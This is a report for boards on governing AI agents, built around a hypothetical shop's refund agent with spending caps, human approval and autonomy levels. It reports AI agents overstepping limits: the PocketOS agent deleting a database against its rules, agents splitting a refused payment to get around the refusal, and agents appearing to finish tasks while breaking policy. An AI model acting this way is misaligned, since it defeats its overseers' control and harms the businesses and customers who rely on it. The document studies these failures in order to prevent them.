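*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The rule the agent quoted afterwards, which appears in ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, was narrower. It banned destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, so it is debatable whether it covered a database. The agent said it had broken every principle it was given, but that doesn't settle whether the rule applied, because a model's explanation of an action may not reflect what produced it.

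An instruction in a prompt is part of the text a model processes, and it makes some actions less likely. An enforced limit is separate software that blocks a prohibited action whatever the model produces. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that depend on the model's cooperation "Pretty Please" policies. It recommends using them to guide an agent, but not to enforce a policy where a hard mechanism is available.

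Tests support this. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), giving an agent the company's written policy greatly reduced violations but left a substantial number. The researchers also had a second AI model check each action before it happened. The three models they tried let through between 10% and 17% of attempted violations, and a checker trained for the purpose still let through about 8%. A benchmark presumably contains far more difficult cases than an ordinary day of refunds, so these rates don't predict the shop's. But they suggest that a second model is a poor substitute for a cap when one fault can cost £4,000 a minute.

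Fixed checks do better on the violations they cover. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested agents that handled bookings for a simulated airline and could appear to finish a job while breaking its policy. The researchers added four checks that compared each proposed change with the database before allowing it. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, in a smaller test that the researchers did not repeat. The agents still failed many tasks for reasons the checks did not cover.

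A check is reliable only if it has the right information. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look correct to an agent but break company policy because of information the agent doesn't have. The shop's agent might refund a customer whom another department had already compensated. A check in the payment system could catch this if it were connected to both sets of records. The checks in *NOMOS* (2026) use information supplied by other systems and the user, and ignore the model's own claims. For a refund, such a check would use the warehouse records, not the agent's report, to confirm that the goods came back.

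The rule can also be wrong. *NOMOS* warns that software without judgement will carry out a flawed rule exactly as written. If someone types a cap of £200,000 instead of £20,000, the payment system will enforce £200,000. A second person should check each rule against the tolerance it is meant to enforce.

IMDA also prefers fixed limits, especially for riskier actions. It accepts AI-based checks for harms that are hard to define in a rule, such as offensive content, and advises extra monitoring or human review where a limit is unreliable. In the refund example, good instructions still help to keep the everyday error rate at 0.2%, so the £58,400 a year depends partly on the prompt. The prompt does not affect the £40,000 ceiling on a single fault.

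### Testing the cap

Before relying on the hourly cap, the shop should try to break it. Using the agent's credentials on a copy of the payment system, a tester requests a refund of £201, then requests smaller refunds that add up to more than £20,000 within the hour. The tester also sends several requests at once. If the running total is £19,800 and four requests for £200 arrive together, the system might check each one against £19,800 and approve all four, taking the total to £20,600. IMDA similarly recommends that companies using OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work.

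Ordinary records are weaker evidence. The shop's log would show no refund above £200 if the cap worked, but also if the agent had never requested a larger one. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), which proposes a method for assessing agents, makes this distinction. A finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, for example, but the company should be able to prove that the instruction could not go out before the required approval. The most useful record shows that the agent made a forbidden request and was refused.

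Test results also go out of date. Gulf News' *The hidden risk of AI agents*, an opinion piece, argues that a passed test can be more dangerous than a failed one if the agent has changed since, because nobody checks again. The author's company commissioned a survey of more than 800 compliance and IT leaders, in which only 34% said their organisation kept a formal inventory of its AI models. The rest would find it hard to know which tests to repeat. If the shop's agent moved to a new model, staff would have to measure the 0.2% error rate again. The cap sits in the payment system, so a new model should not affect it, but staff would have to retest it if that system changed.

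### Ten agents and one model

Suppose the shop now has ten agents that pay out money, all running on the same model. The nine new ones do smaller jobs, such as compensating customers for late parcels, and each of the ten has its own cap of £20,000 an hour. If a faulty version of the model affects them all, each can lose £40,000 across two clock hours. The total of £400,000 is eight times the event tolerance of £50,000, even though every cap has worked. At £4,000 a minute each, the agents would pass that tolerance in 75 seconds.

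Long before companies used AI agents, risk managers knew that risks in different parts of a business might compound each other. The FSB told banks to consider this in 2013. NIST notes that the combined risk across several systems can be too great and need reducing. Agents add a shared model, which can make ten activities that look separate fail in the same way at the same time.

The shop needs a shared cap for all ten agents. If together they pay out £14,000 in their busiest normal hour, a cap of £20,000 an hour leaves enough room and brings the worst loss over two clock hours back to £40,000. One faulty agent could then use up the whole allowance and leave the other nine unable to pay anybody, so each agent should also have a smaller individual cap.

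If the business grows until normal payments exceed £20,000 an hour, the shop will have to raise the shared cap, and two clock hours of faulty payments could then cost more than £50,000. It would have to stop faults faster, avoid moving all its agents to a new model on the same day, or ask the board for a larger tolerance. The annual tolerance also covers all the agents, and the refund agent's ordinary errors leave £41,600 of it for the other nine agents and any serious fault.

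Some failures involving several agents cost the company nothing. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks refunds above a certain size to protect revenue. Both agents may be working within their limits, but the first could promise a customer a refund that never arrives.

### Harms without a price

The shop's £100,000 does not count that customer's loss, and other harms are even harder to express in pounds. If the agent refused more refund requests from one ethnic group than from another, the refunds withheld might total very little. A board also cannot budget for unlawful discrimination. The same steps can still work if the number measures something other than money. The FSB says that even limits on risks such as reputational damage should be measurable, if only through a qualitative assessment.

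To check for discrimination, the shop could send a test copy of the agent 1,000 pairs of requests that are identical except for the customer's name, with one name in each pair typical of one ethnic group and the other typical of another. If the approval rates differ by half a percentage point, staff investigate, and if they differ by a full point, the shop suspends the agent. These thresholds don't mean that the board accepts discrimination below them, but very small gaps can arise by chance. The test can only find the kinds of unfairness that somebody thought to look for.

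For privacy, it is often better to remove the possibility of harm than to measure it. NIST gives the example of a university with no appetite for losing sensitive data. The university accepts that up to 10% of students' laptops may be lost or stolen, but only if it bars sensitive information from them, so nobody has to estimate the cost of a leaked record. The refund agent can likewise work without full card numbers, but it needs names and orders and could still disclose those. Zero tolerance for such disclosures cannot guarantee that none will happen, but it can ensure that even one has consequences. For example, the board can ask to hear about every confirmed disclosure.

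### False precision

Some risk specialists think that turning risk appetite into limits makes guesses look exact. Marks calls risk appetite a flawed concept, though he accepts that many companies have to use it.

The refund figures partly support the critics. Suppose staff check 100 refunds a day and find 23 wrong ones among the 9,200 they check in a quarter. That is 0.25%, which is above the expected 0.2%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.16% to 0.38%, which means an annual loss of between £46,000 and £110,000. Ordinary errors alone would exceed the annual tolerance at a rate of 0.34%, so the board cannot tell from this sample whether the agent is within it. Checking four times as many refunds would roughly halve the range.

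The £40,000 ceiling on a single fault is more reliable because it depends on the cap working and on staff stopping the agent within an hour, both of which the shop can test. Directors should trust figures like this more than estimated error rates, and should ask for a range with every estimate.

Putting a number on the appetite can also lead a manager to relax the checks, as if £41,600 of unused tolerance were money to spend. And the £40 average leaves out staff time and the customers who never come back. But stating the appetite only in words solves neither problem, and "low" is also a guess, one that nobody can show was wrong.

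How often the numbers should change is less clear. In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Deneen DeFiore, the security chief of United Airlines, said that companies would have to revisit their principles for AI weekly or even daily, instead of quarterly. That pace suits limits, which staff can tighten in minutes when an agent starts to behave oddly. Tolerances should change less often, because the £50,000 figure would not restrain anyone if management could raise it whenever a loss came close.

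### The quarterly report

Rich Isenberg, the McKinsey partner who chaired the same discussion, said, without giving a source, that fewer than 25% of boards look at cybersecurity measures that relate to business impact. Reports on agents can easily have the same fault. Directors learn little from a report that the shop has ten agents and blocked 3,000 requests. They agreed to tolerate a certain loss, so the report should show how close the company is to it. The warning level for each indicator should leave management time to act before the company exceeds the tolerance.

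The shop's report on its ten agents for July to September might look like this:

| Indicator | Warning | Tolerance or limit | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast loss from agent errors this year | £80,000 | £100,000 | £89,000 (£69,000 so far) | Warning |
| Largest loss from one event | £40,000 | £50,000 | £17,000 | Within tolerance |
| Most paid by all agents in a clock hour | £16,000 | £20,000 | £20,600 | Breach |
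| Refunds paid in error | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.25% (range 0.16% to 0.38%) | Warning |
| Valid requests refused, worst month | 0.7% | 1% | 0.6% | Within tolerance |
| Approval gap in paired name tests | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.2 points | No action needed |
| Longest time taken to stop an agent | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 22 minutes | Within limit |

On 12 August a faulty update caused the refund agent to make 85 refunds of £200 that the shop did not owe. The hourly cap stopped the payments, but only after four simultaneous requests had taken the total £600 over the limit. The payment system now processes requests one at a time, and the cap passed a new test on 14 August. The technology executive is accountable for the repair.

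As an exception, the agent may refund up to £350 for a recalled coffee machine from 2 September to 31 October. The head of customer service requested this and the technology executive approved it. The hourly cap has not changed, so neither has the most the shop can lose in an hour.

Management should tell the board about a serious breach without waiting for the end of the quarter. The FSB expects a bank's chief executive to have a policy for doing this, and the shop's policy could be to telephone the chair about any loss above £50,000. August's fault was much smaller, but the directors still have a decision to make. The forecast of £89,000 assumes that nothing else goes wrong before the end of the year, and a second fault of the same size would take the total to £106,000. The directors can ask management to lower the hourly cap for the last three months, which may delay some customers' refunds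 before Christmas, or they can accept the higher figure and record their reasons.

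## Deciding when a person must approve an agent's action

The online shop's caps limit the loss from a sudden fault, but they don't prevent the four refunds a day that its agent pays by mistake, since almost all of those are well below £200. The shop could have staff check refunds before the agent pays them. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many refunds staff have time to read properly and how many of the mistakes they would notice.

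### Four ways to involve a person

When a person must approve each action, the agent prepares a refund and the payment system holds it until someone agrees. A threshold reduces the work because only refunds above a certain size have to wait. With sampling, the agent pays refunds immediately and staff check a random selection later. This can't stop a payment, but it shows how often the agent is wrong. Under supervision by exception, the agent works alone until an alarm alerts a person, for instance when one customer receives a third refund in a month. Problems that nobody thought to define won't trigger the alarm.

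A company can use several of these for the same agent. The refund agent might look up orders freely, pay small refunds on its own, and wait for approval before paying large ones.

An approval should cover one exact action. If a reviewer agrees to refund £150 and the agent then changes the amount, the payment system should require a new approval. A refusal should also block workarounds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route after a person denies a request. For example, an agent that is refused a £150 payment might try two payments of £75.

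### The five roles in the Mills Review

An autonomy level describes how far an agent may decide and act without a person's approval. *The Mills Review* (2026), a report on AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines five levels, each named after the person's role. The scale draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025). The last column applies the scale to the shop.

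| Person's role | What the AI does | What the person still controls | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task on request | Every decision and action | A clerk asks for a summary of a complaint, then handles the refund |
| Collaborator | Plans and works with the person | The shared plan, and what happens next | Clerk and agent work out what to refund on a partly damaged order |
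| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | The decision | The agent recommends £35 and the clerk chooses the amount |
| Approver | Prepares or starts an action | Whether key steps go ahead | The agent sets up the payment and the clerk releases it |
| Observer | Acts continuously within set boundaries | The boundaries, and when to step in | The agent pays and the clerk watches totals and samples |

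Mills describes the consultant role in two ways. In the executive summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but elsewhere the AI leads, carries out tasks and asks for guidance when needed. Under the second description, the agent could ask a clerk whether a kettle was faulty and then decide by itself to pay a refund. A company that adopts the scale should write down which meaning it uses.

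The approver role is probably the easiest to perform badly. An approver can click a button without thinking about the amount, which a consultant would have to choose. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at this level. In their version, an observer is even less involved in individual decisions, and can read the agent's logs but intervene only by switching it off.

Mills does not expect every use of AI to move through all five levels, and warns that having a person "in the loop" will not be enough. The company also has to specify what that person should do, what information they see, when they can intervene and how they record an objection.

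### What UK financial firms allow

The Bank of England and the FCA asked firms about this in their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 26 October 2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Agents supported people's decisions at 80% of firms and carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%. At 22%, agents had conditional autonomy, with a person approving certain actions. Firms could evidently report more than one kind of use. Only 2%, about two firms, reported broad autonomy, meaning agents could start and carry out actions with limited human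 involvement at the time.

The shop's refund agent would be unusual among these firms. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes.

The 2% figure may understate how often agents act without approval. An agent that does a narrow task within predefined rules could still fit Mills's observer level if nobody approves each action. Different definitions may also explain much of the contrast with a June report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. According to CIO Dive, the alliance found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy.

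Firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey widely reported human approval and checks before launch, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A firm without monitoring may know who approved an action but not how often approved actions turn out to be wrong. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the survey results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

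### What it costs to review refunds

Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to read the customer's message, open the order and check that the goods came back. Reviewing all 2,000 of the shop's daily refunds would take 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. That would occupy about 15 people, each reviewing for just under seven hours. The shop pays refunds seven days a week, so it would need at least 21 people on five-day weeks. At £15 an hour, the reviews would cost £547,500 a year, to prevent errors that cost £58,400.

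Reviewing only the largest 5% of refunds, or 100 a day, takes five hours. Suppose these are the refunds of £120 or more and average £150. The other 1,900 refunds, worth £65,000 of the £80,000 the agent pays each day, go out unchecked.

If mistakes are equally common at every size, the agent makes one wrong large refund every five days and 3.8 wrong small ones every day. Even a reviewer who caught every wrong large refund would prevent only £30 of the £160 lost daily. The remaining £130 a day comes to £47,450 a year. The review costs £75 a day, which is more than it saves on ordinary errors.

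The threshold is more useful against a sudden fault. It would have held all 85 of the wrong £200 refunds in August, which cost the shop £17,000. If reviewers caught every error, preventing that loss and £10,950 a year of ordinary errors would roughly cover their annual cost of £27,375. But if the same fault had produced refunds of £119, none would have needed approval, and at 20 a minute they would have reached the £20,000 hourly cap in a little over eight minutes. A fraudster who discovers the threshold can also avoid review by asking for £119.

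The threshold also doesn't catch valid requests that the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal leaves no payment to approve. The shop still needs its separate sample of refusals.

The shop's existing random sample of 100 refunds a day takes another five hours. It rarely catches an individual mistake, but it covers small refunds as well as large ones. If a fault made 5% of all refunds wrong, the day's sample would contain about five of them, enough for staff to notice and investigate. The shop has enough staff time for both checks, which together take ten hours a day.

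The approval process also needs a plan for a full queue. A fault that produces 20 large refunds a minute would send the reviewer 600 in half an hour, which would take 30 hours to review. The payment system could pause the agent once 30 refunds are waiting. Otherwise the reviewer will be under pressure to clear the queue by reading less.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Human reviewers are subject to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers make no mistakes.

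In a medical experiment, wrong suggestions from an AI made even very experienced reviewers less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes this earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammogram cases with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

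Other studies find a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, AI improved performance overall, and automation bias appeared in about 7% of cases on a narrow count. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public and found rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in its two samples. These studies count different things, so the shop can't take a general rate from them.

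Two recent experiments come closer to testing how people approve an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action spent about eight seconds on each and let through 40% of those that went beyond the request.

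A second group of 44 people saw fewer requests because an AI model had already allowed eight harmless actions. The model referred the other ten to them, including all seven excessive ones, and people still approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but 81% of their rules required the agent to ask them, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were then asked about. The third group's result is less reliable because recruitment for it was only partly random.

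Yan's figures probably overstate the problem for a company. An action beyond the request isn't always harmful. For example, 88% of the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Participants also had none of their own money at stake.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what reviewers need to see. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the right auditor a file that looked harmless but that it had built from raw invoices.

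The volunteers used one of four screens, with 20 people on each:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
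| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. Even so, the shop's reviewers should see the warehouse record and any earlier refunds on the order, so they don't have to rely on the agent's summary. People using the best of the four screens still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

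Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' work on software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success in finding defects varied between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a redesigned review screen helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

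These results probably overstate how well a reviewer would do in an ordinary job. Half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe, as were 30% of the radiologists' suggestions, but only one in 500 of the shop's refunds is wrong. A clerk who reads 100 refunds a day would see a wrong one about once a week, and is unlikely to stay as alert as a volunteer in a 20-minute experiment.

A little extra effort can also change what a reviewer decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If the shop's clerks can approve a refund with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, they will probably reject too few.

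### Is approval a substitute for design?

The case against human approval is that it reassures everyone and replaces proper limits on the agent. Managers can launch an agent without working out what it might do wrong, because they expect someone to be watching. If it does harm, they can blame the clerk who clicked "approve". Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that let the most through.

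People also turn approval off when it becomes tiresome. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do.

Some financial firms have similar doubts. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that the use of agents had cast doubt on the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", and that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Firms would save money by employing fewer reviewers, so they have a reason to prefer this view, but the experiments give it some support.

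Even an imperfect reviewer stops many excessive actions. Yan's first group blocked about 60% of them and let through 94% of the actions the user needed. Automatic checks can do better where there is a clear written rule. When Hossain and colleagues used software to block forbidden actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But that software needed an instruction to enforce, such as "summary totals only", while a clerk may notice that a customer's story makes no sense even if no rule mentions it.

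The critics are right about approval used instead of a cap, but approval combined with a cap is much easier to defend, especially if the reviewer gets only a few cases with good evidence. A company can check which kind it has by working out how much it could lose if the reviewer approved everything. With the hourly cap, the refund agent could lose £40,000 if staff stopped a fault within the hour, and the board has said it can bear that loss. If the loss would be intolerable, the company needs another control as well as the reviewer.

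### A rule for choosing the level

Mills expects financial firms to automate routine actions that are easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on actions that are high in value or important to a customer. To turn this into a rule, a company can estimate the most harm an action could do before someone stopped it, subtract the harm it could undo, and compare the remainder with the harm the board will tolerate from one event.

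Speed matters because harm builds up in the time people take to notice it. Without the hourly cap, the shop's engineer would stop a fault too late to keep the loss within the event tolerance, so watching for exceptions would not be enough. At PocketOS, only approval beforehand or a technical limit could have prevented the deletion, which took nine seconds.

| What the company finds | Who decides | Example at the shop |
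|---|---|---|
| One action could cause harm beyond the tolerance that nobody can undo | A person decides each time, with a technical limit as well | Paying a supplier £60,000 |
| A series of actions could exceed the tolerance before anyone stopped it | A person approves each action until a cap brings the loss within tolerance | Refunds without an hourly cap |
| Possible harm is within tolerance, but the record is short or poor | A person approves each action while staff measure the errors | A new type of refund |
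| Possible harm and measured errors are both within tolerance | The agent acts alone, with samples and alarms | Refunds under £120 |

An agent's good record should not outweigh the harm a mistake could do when deciding whether a person must approve its actions. Suppose an agent makes ten supplier payments of £60,000 a month and gets all 120 right in its first year. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, or three wrong payments a year. Evidence builds up much faster for refunds. At 100 refunds a day, it would take nine days to check about 880, which, if all were correct, would be enough to show that the error rate was below the 0.34% that the annual tolerance allows.

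Software can then apply the company's decisions about which actions need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking forbidden actions first, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. This keeps the reviewer's queue short, but it depends on sorting the actions correctly. If someone classes a permanent deletion as low-risk, it will go ahead without review.

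### When to raise or lower the level

The best reason to give an agent more autonomy is a low error rate in a random sample of its actions, with even the upper end of the estimated range within tolerance. A long run of approvals is much weaker evidence because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns, people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a clerk has approved 5,000 refunds in a row, the agent may be very accurate, or the clerk may have stopped checking.

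The shop can find out which by testing the reviewers. Over a month, it adds 50 requests it knows are wrong to the approval queue and blocks their payments. If the clerks approve 20, they are catching only 60% of mistakes, and the shop should not count on them to catch more. If they catch nearly all 50 and find almost nothing wrong with the agent's own requests, the agent is probably doing well. The shop might then raise the approval threshold from £120 to £150 and keep sampling.

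Some events should lower the level at once, including a new model, a breach of a limit, a rise in sampled errors and a near miss, meaning a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. An unfamiliar kind of request should also lower it, because a good record on kettles is weak evidence that the agent can handle a recalled coffee machine. A poor result in the reviewers' test should lower it too, but clerks who miss mistakes need better evidence or a shorter queue more than they need extra refunds to approve. They may also need a lower cap as a backstop.

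Raising the level should require both the head of customer service, who is responsible for the result, and the technology executive, who can confirm that the caps work, to agree. Either should be able to lower it alone. If one of them lowers it unnecessarily, some customers will wait a day longer for their money.

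## How agents are approved, run and retired

Besides setting an agent's autonomy level, somebody has to agree that the company needs the agent, issue its credentials, test it, deploy it, review later changes and eventually switch it off. These decisions, and the people and money they require, make up much of the operating model.

The online shop's agent for late parcels is a simple example. It is one of the nine smaller agents that pay customers, and the shop's own engineers built it.

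| Step | Who decides | Record | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of customer service | One-page case for the agent | Staff build the agent first and ask afterwards |
| Risk classification | Technology executive's staff, whom the chief risk officer's staff can challenge | Risk class and largest possible loss | They consider the intended job but not everything the agent can reach |
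| Registration | Technology executive's staff, who reject incomplete entries | Register entry | Nobody updates the entry |
| Identity and credentials | Security chief | Log of permissions, with expiry dates | An engineer copies an employee's access |
| Testing | Testers who did not build the agent | Results, including forbidden actions attempted | Too few cases, or only easy ones |
| Release | Head of customer service and technology executive | Signed decision with conditions | A trial gradually becomes the full service |
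| Monitoring | Head of customer service for errors, engineer on duty for faults | Checked samples and alarm log | Nobody has time to read them |
| Change | The people who approved the release | Change record with new test results | Small changes add up unnoticed |
| Retirement | Head of customer service | Closing entry and proof that the credentials are dead | The credentials outlive the agent |

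### Request and classification

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises companies to consider alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process altogether. The shop receives 300 complaints a day about late parcels. For 200 of them, the courier's records show how late the parcel was, so ordinary software can pay £5 for each day of delay. Only the other 100 go to the agent, because they require some reading. For instance, the courier may have recorded a parcel as delivered when it was at a neighbour's house for three days.

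The agent may pay up to £15 a claim and £300 in a clock hour. A fault that staff stop within an hour could span two clock hours, so it could cost £600 at most. If the agent paid 1% of claims wrongly, at an average of £8, the shop would lose about £2,920 a year. Both figures are small compared with the board's tolerances.

But they assume that the agent can only make payments. David Baum, who runs the AI governance software company Roval, says in TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap* that companies should also classify agents by "blast radius", the damage an agent could do with everything it has access to. If the late-parcel agent could edit the customer database, it could corrupt every customer's address. The shop therefore limits it to reading orders and tracking records and creating small payments.

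The six security agencies go further and advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The late-parcel agent arguably qualifies, but the refund agent probably doesn't, because it pays out £80,000 a day. A company that uses an agent for riskier or more sensitive tasks than the agencies advise should record why.

### What the register should contain

A useful register entry lets an engineer who has never heard of the agent find out what it can do and whom to call.

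| Field | Entry for the late-parcel agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier, version and status | PARCEL-07, version 3, live |
| Purpose and exclusions | Settles disputed late deliveries; does not handle lost parcels |
| Owners | Named business, technical and risk oversight owners, each with a deputy |
| Model and instructions | Exact version of each |
| Tools and permissions | Reads orders and tracking; creates payments up to £15 |
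| Data and memory | Customer's message and order; keeps nothing between claims |
| Credentials | Who issued them and when they expire, but not the keys themselves |
| Limits and autonomy | £15 a claim, £300 a clock hour; acts alone, with daily samples |
| Risk class | Low, with the reasons and largest possible loss |
| Connections | Uses the payment system; may not create or instruct other agents |
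| Evidence | Dates and results of the latest tests, and the release decision |
| Next review | 1 March, or earlier if something important changes |
| Stopping it | Who can do so, how, and which staff take over its work |

Most of these fields come from two papers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the owner, tools, model, memory, approval thresholds and right to create other agents, among others. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds the business purpose, the connected systems and a scheduled review date. The last field is worth adding because staff are most likely to need the register urgently when an agent is going wrong.

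A register soon becomes inaccurate if people have to remember to update it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't in it. The shop could check it each month against the credentials in use and the bills from its model supplier. A bill with no matching entry may mean somebody has built an agent without telling IT.

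### Giving the agent its own identity

The late-parcel agent needs its own identity so that anyone reading the payment log can tell its payments from those of a clerk or another agent. IMDA also recommends recording whether an agent is acting independently or on behalf of a particular person.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* favours a permanent identity record and narrow permissions that soon expire. At the shop, PARCEL-07 keeps the same name throughout its life, but its key to the payment system lasts an hour. The system issues a new key only if the register lists the agent as live. If staff mark the agent "suspended" in the register but forget to revoke its key, it can still pay customers for at most an hour.

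### Testing and release

In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) propose that the register should control an agent's progress as well as record it. In their system, an agent starts as a draft and is then approved, published, deprecated and retired. Software checks the agent's test scores against fixed thresholds before each promotion, and a person must also sign off before the agent goes live.

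Kang and Wang tried this on six agents that answered human resources questions, using mock data. Each agent first got five prompts and had to answer 90% correctly, so one wrong answer should have meant failure. One agent scored 80%, yet the paper records it as passing. Agents using the same model later scored 0.22 out of 1 for helpfulness in longer conversations, where the threshold was 0.70, and the researchers kept them out of live service. The trial shows that such a system can run, but it was too small to show whether the system prevents failures in a real company.

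Five prompts are also far too few for a release decision. An agent that answered all five correctly could still be wrong up to 45% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company should set the threshold according to how many errors it can tolerate. At 90% correct, the late-parcel agent would mishandle ten claims a day.

The shop tests its agent on two weeks of real claims, 1,400 in all. Clerks decide each claim before they see the agent's answer, so it can't influence them. Suppose the agent would have made six wrong payments, or 0.43%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.16% to 0.93%, which is below the 1% that the head of customer service agreed to accept.

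Sure's *CAGE-1* method, still only a proposal, scores an agent on twelve subjects, including its authority, its tools and how safely it fails. The company can then approve the agent, restrict it, have it fixed, reject it or keep monitoring it. The shop restricts its agent to settling claims about one courier for two weeks.

GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, also restricted its AI coding agents at first. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without external tools. GovTech used that time to build central logging, test its safeguards against attack and make approvals less tiring for reviewers, according to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* by Rajah & Tann, a law firm that contributed to the updated framework. The firm gives no figures for how many problems the first phase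 prevented.

The release record should identify the exact model, instructions, tools and limits that the company approved, so that engineers can restore all of them together if a later version fails. Restoring the old instructions while keeping the new model would create a combination nobody had tested.

### Monitoring with an error budget

Once an agent is live, the company needs to know when the agent's errors justify reducing its autonomy. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) adapts the "error budget", which engineers use to decide how much downtime a website can have. The agent's budget is the number of decisions multiplied by the share the company allows to be wrong. An agent can gain autonomy while much of its budget remains, and loses autonomy as it uses the budget up.

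Clerks check 20 of the late-parcel agent's 100 daily claims, or 600 a month. An error budget of 1% allows six errors in that sample. If clerks find the sixth error on the 12th of the month, a person has to approve every payment until the owners understand the cause.

This rule will sometimes trigger by chance. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would reach six errors in about one month in twelve. The shop can accept that because approving all 100 claims takes only five hours a day.

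The late-parcel agent could also pass bad data to another agent even if it works perfectly. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one agent wrongly records an unusual login as a break-in in a shared record. Other agents read the record and lock thousands of accounts, and staff receive thousands of alerts that each look plausible. The researchers also classified 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents and found that 82% involved weaknesses at more than one level, such as both the agent and its human supervision. Their studies don't test whether companies that adopt the framework's controls have fewer failures.

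### Why approval goes stale

The security agencies give a hypothetical example of a company that lets an agent handle purchasing. To save time, the company grants it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. The example shows how a permission can become more dangerous after approval even if nobody changes it.

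An agent can also gain new abilities without any change to the company's code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that this happens when the operator of an outside tool changes what the tool does or the description it provides to the model. A new model version may leave the agent's permissions as they were but change how the agent uses them. Baum gives the example of a new model that is just confident enough to pass a threshold the old one never reached, and so makes a decision it should have left to someone else.

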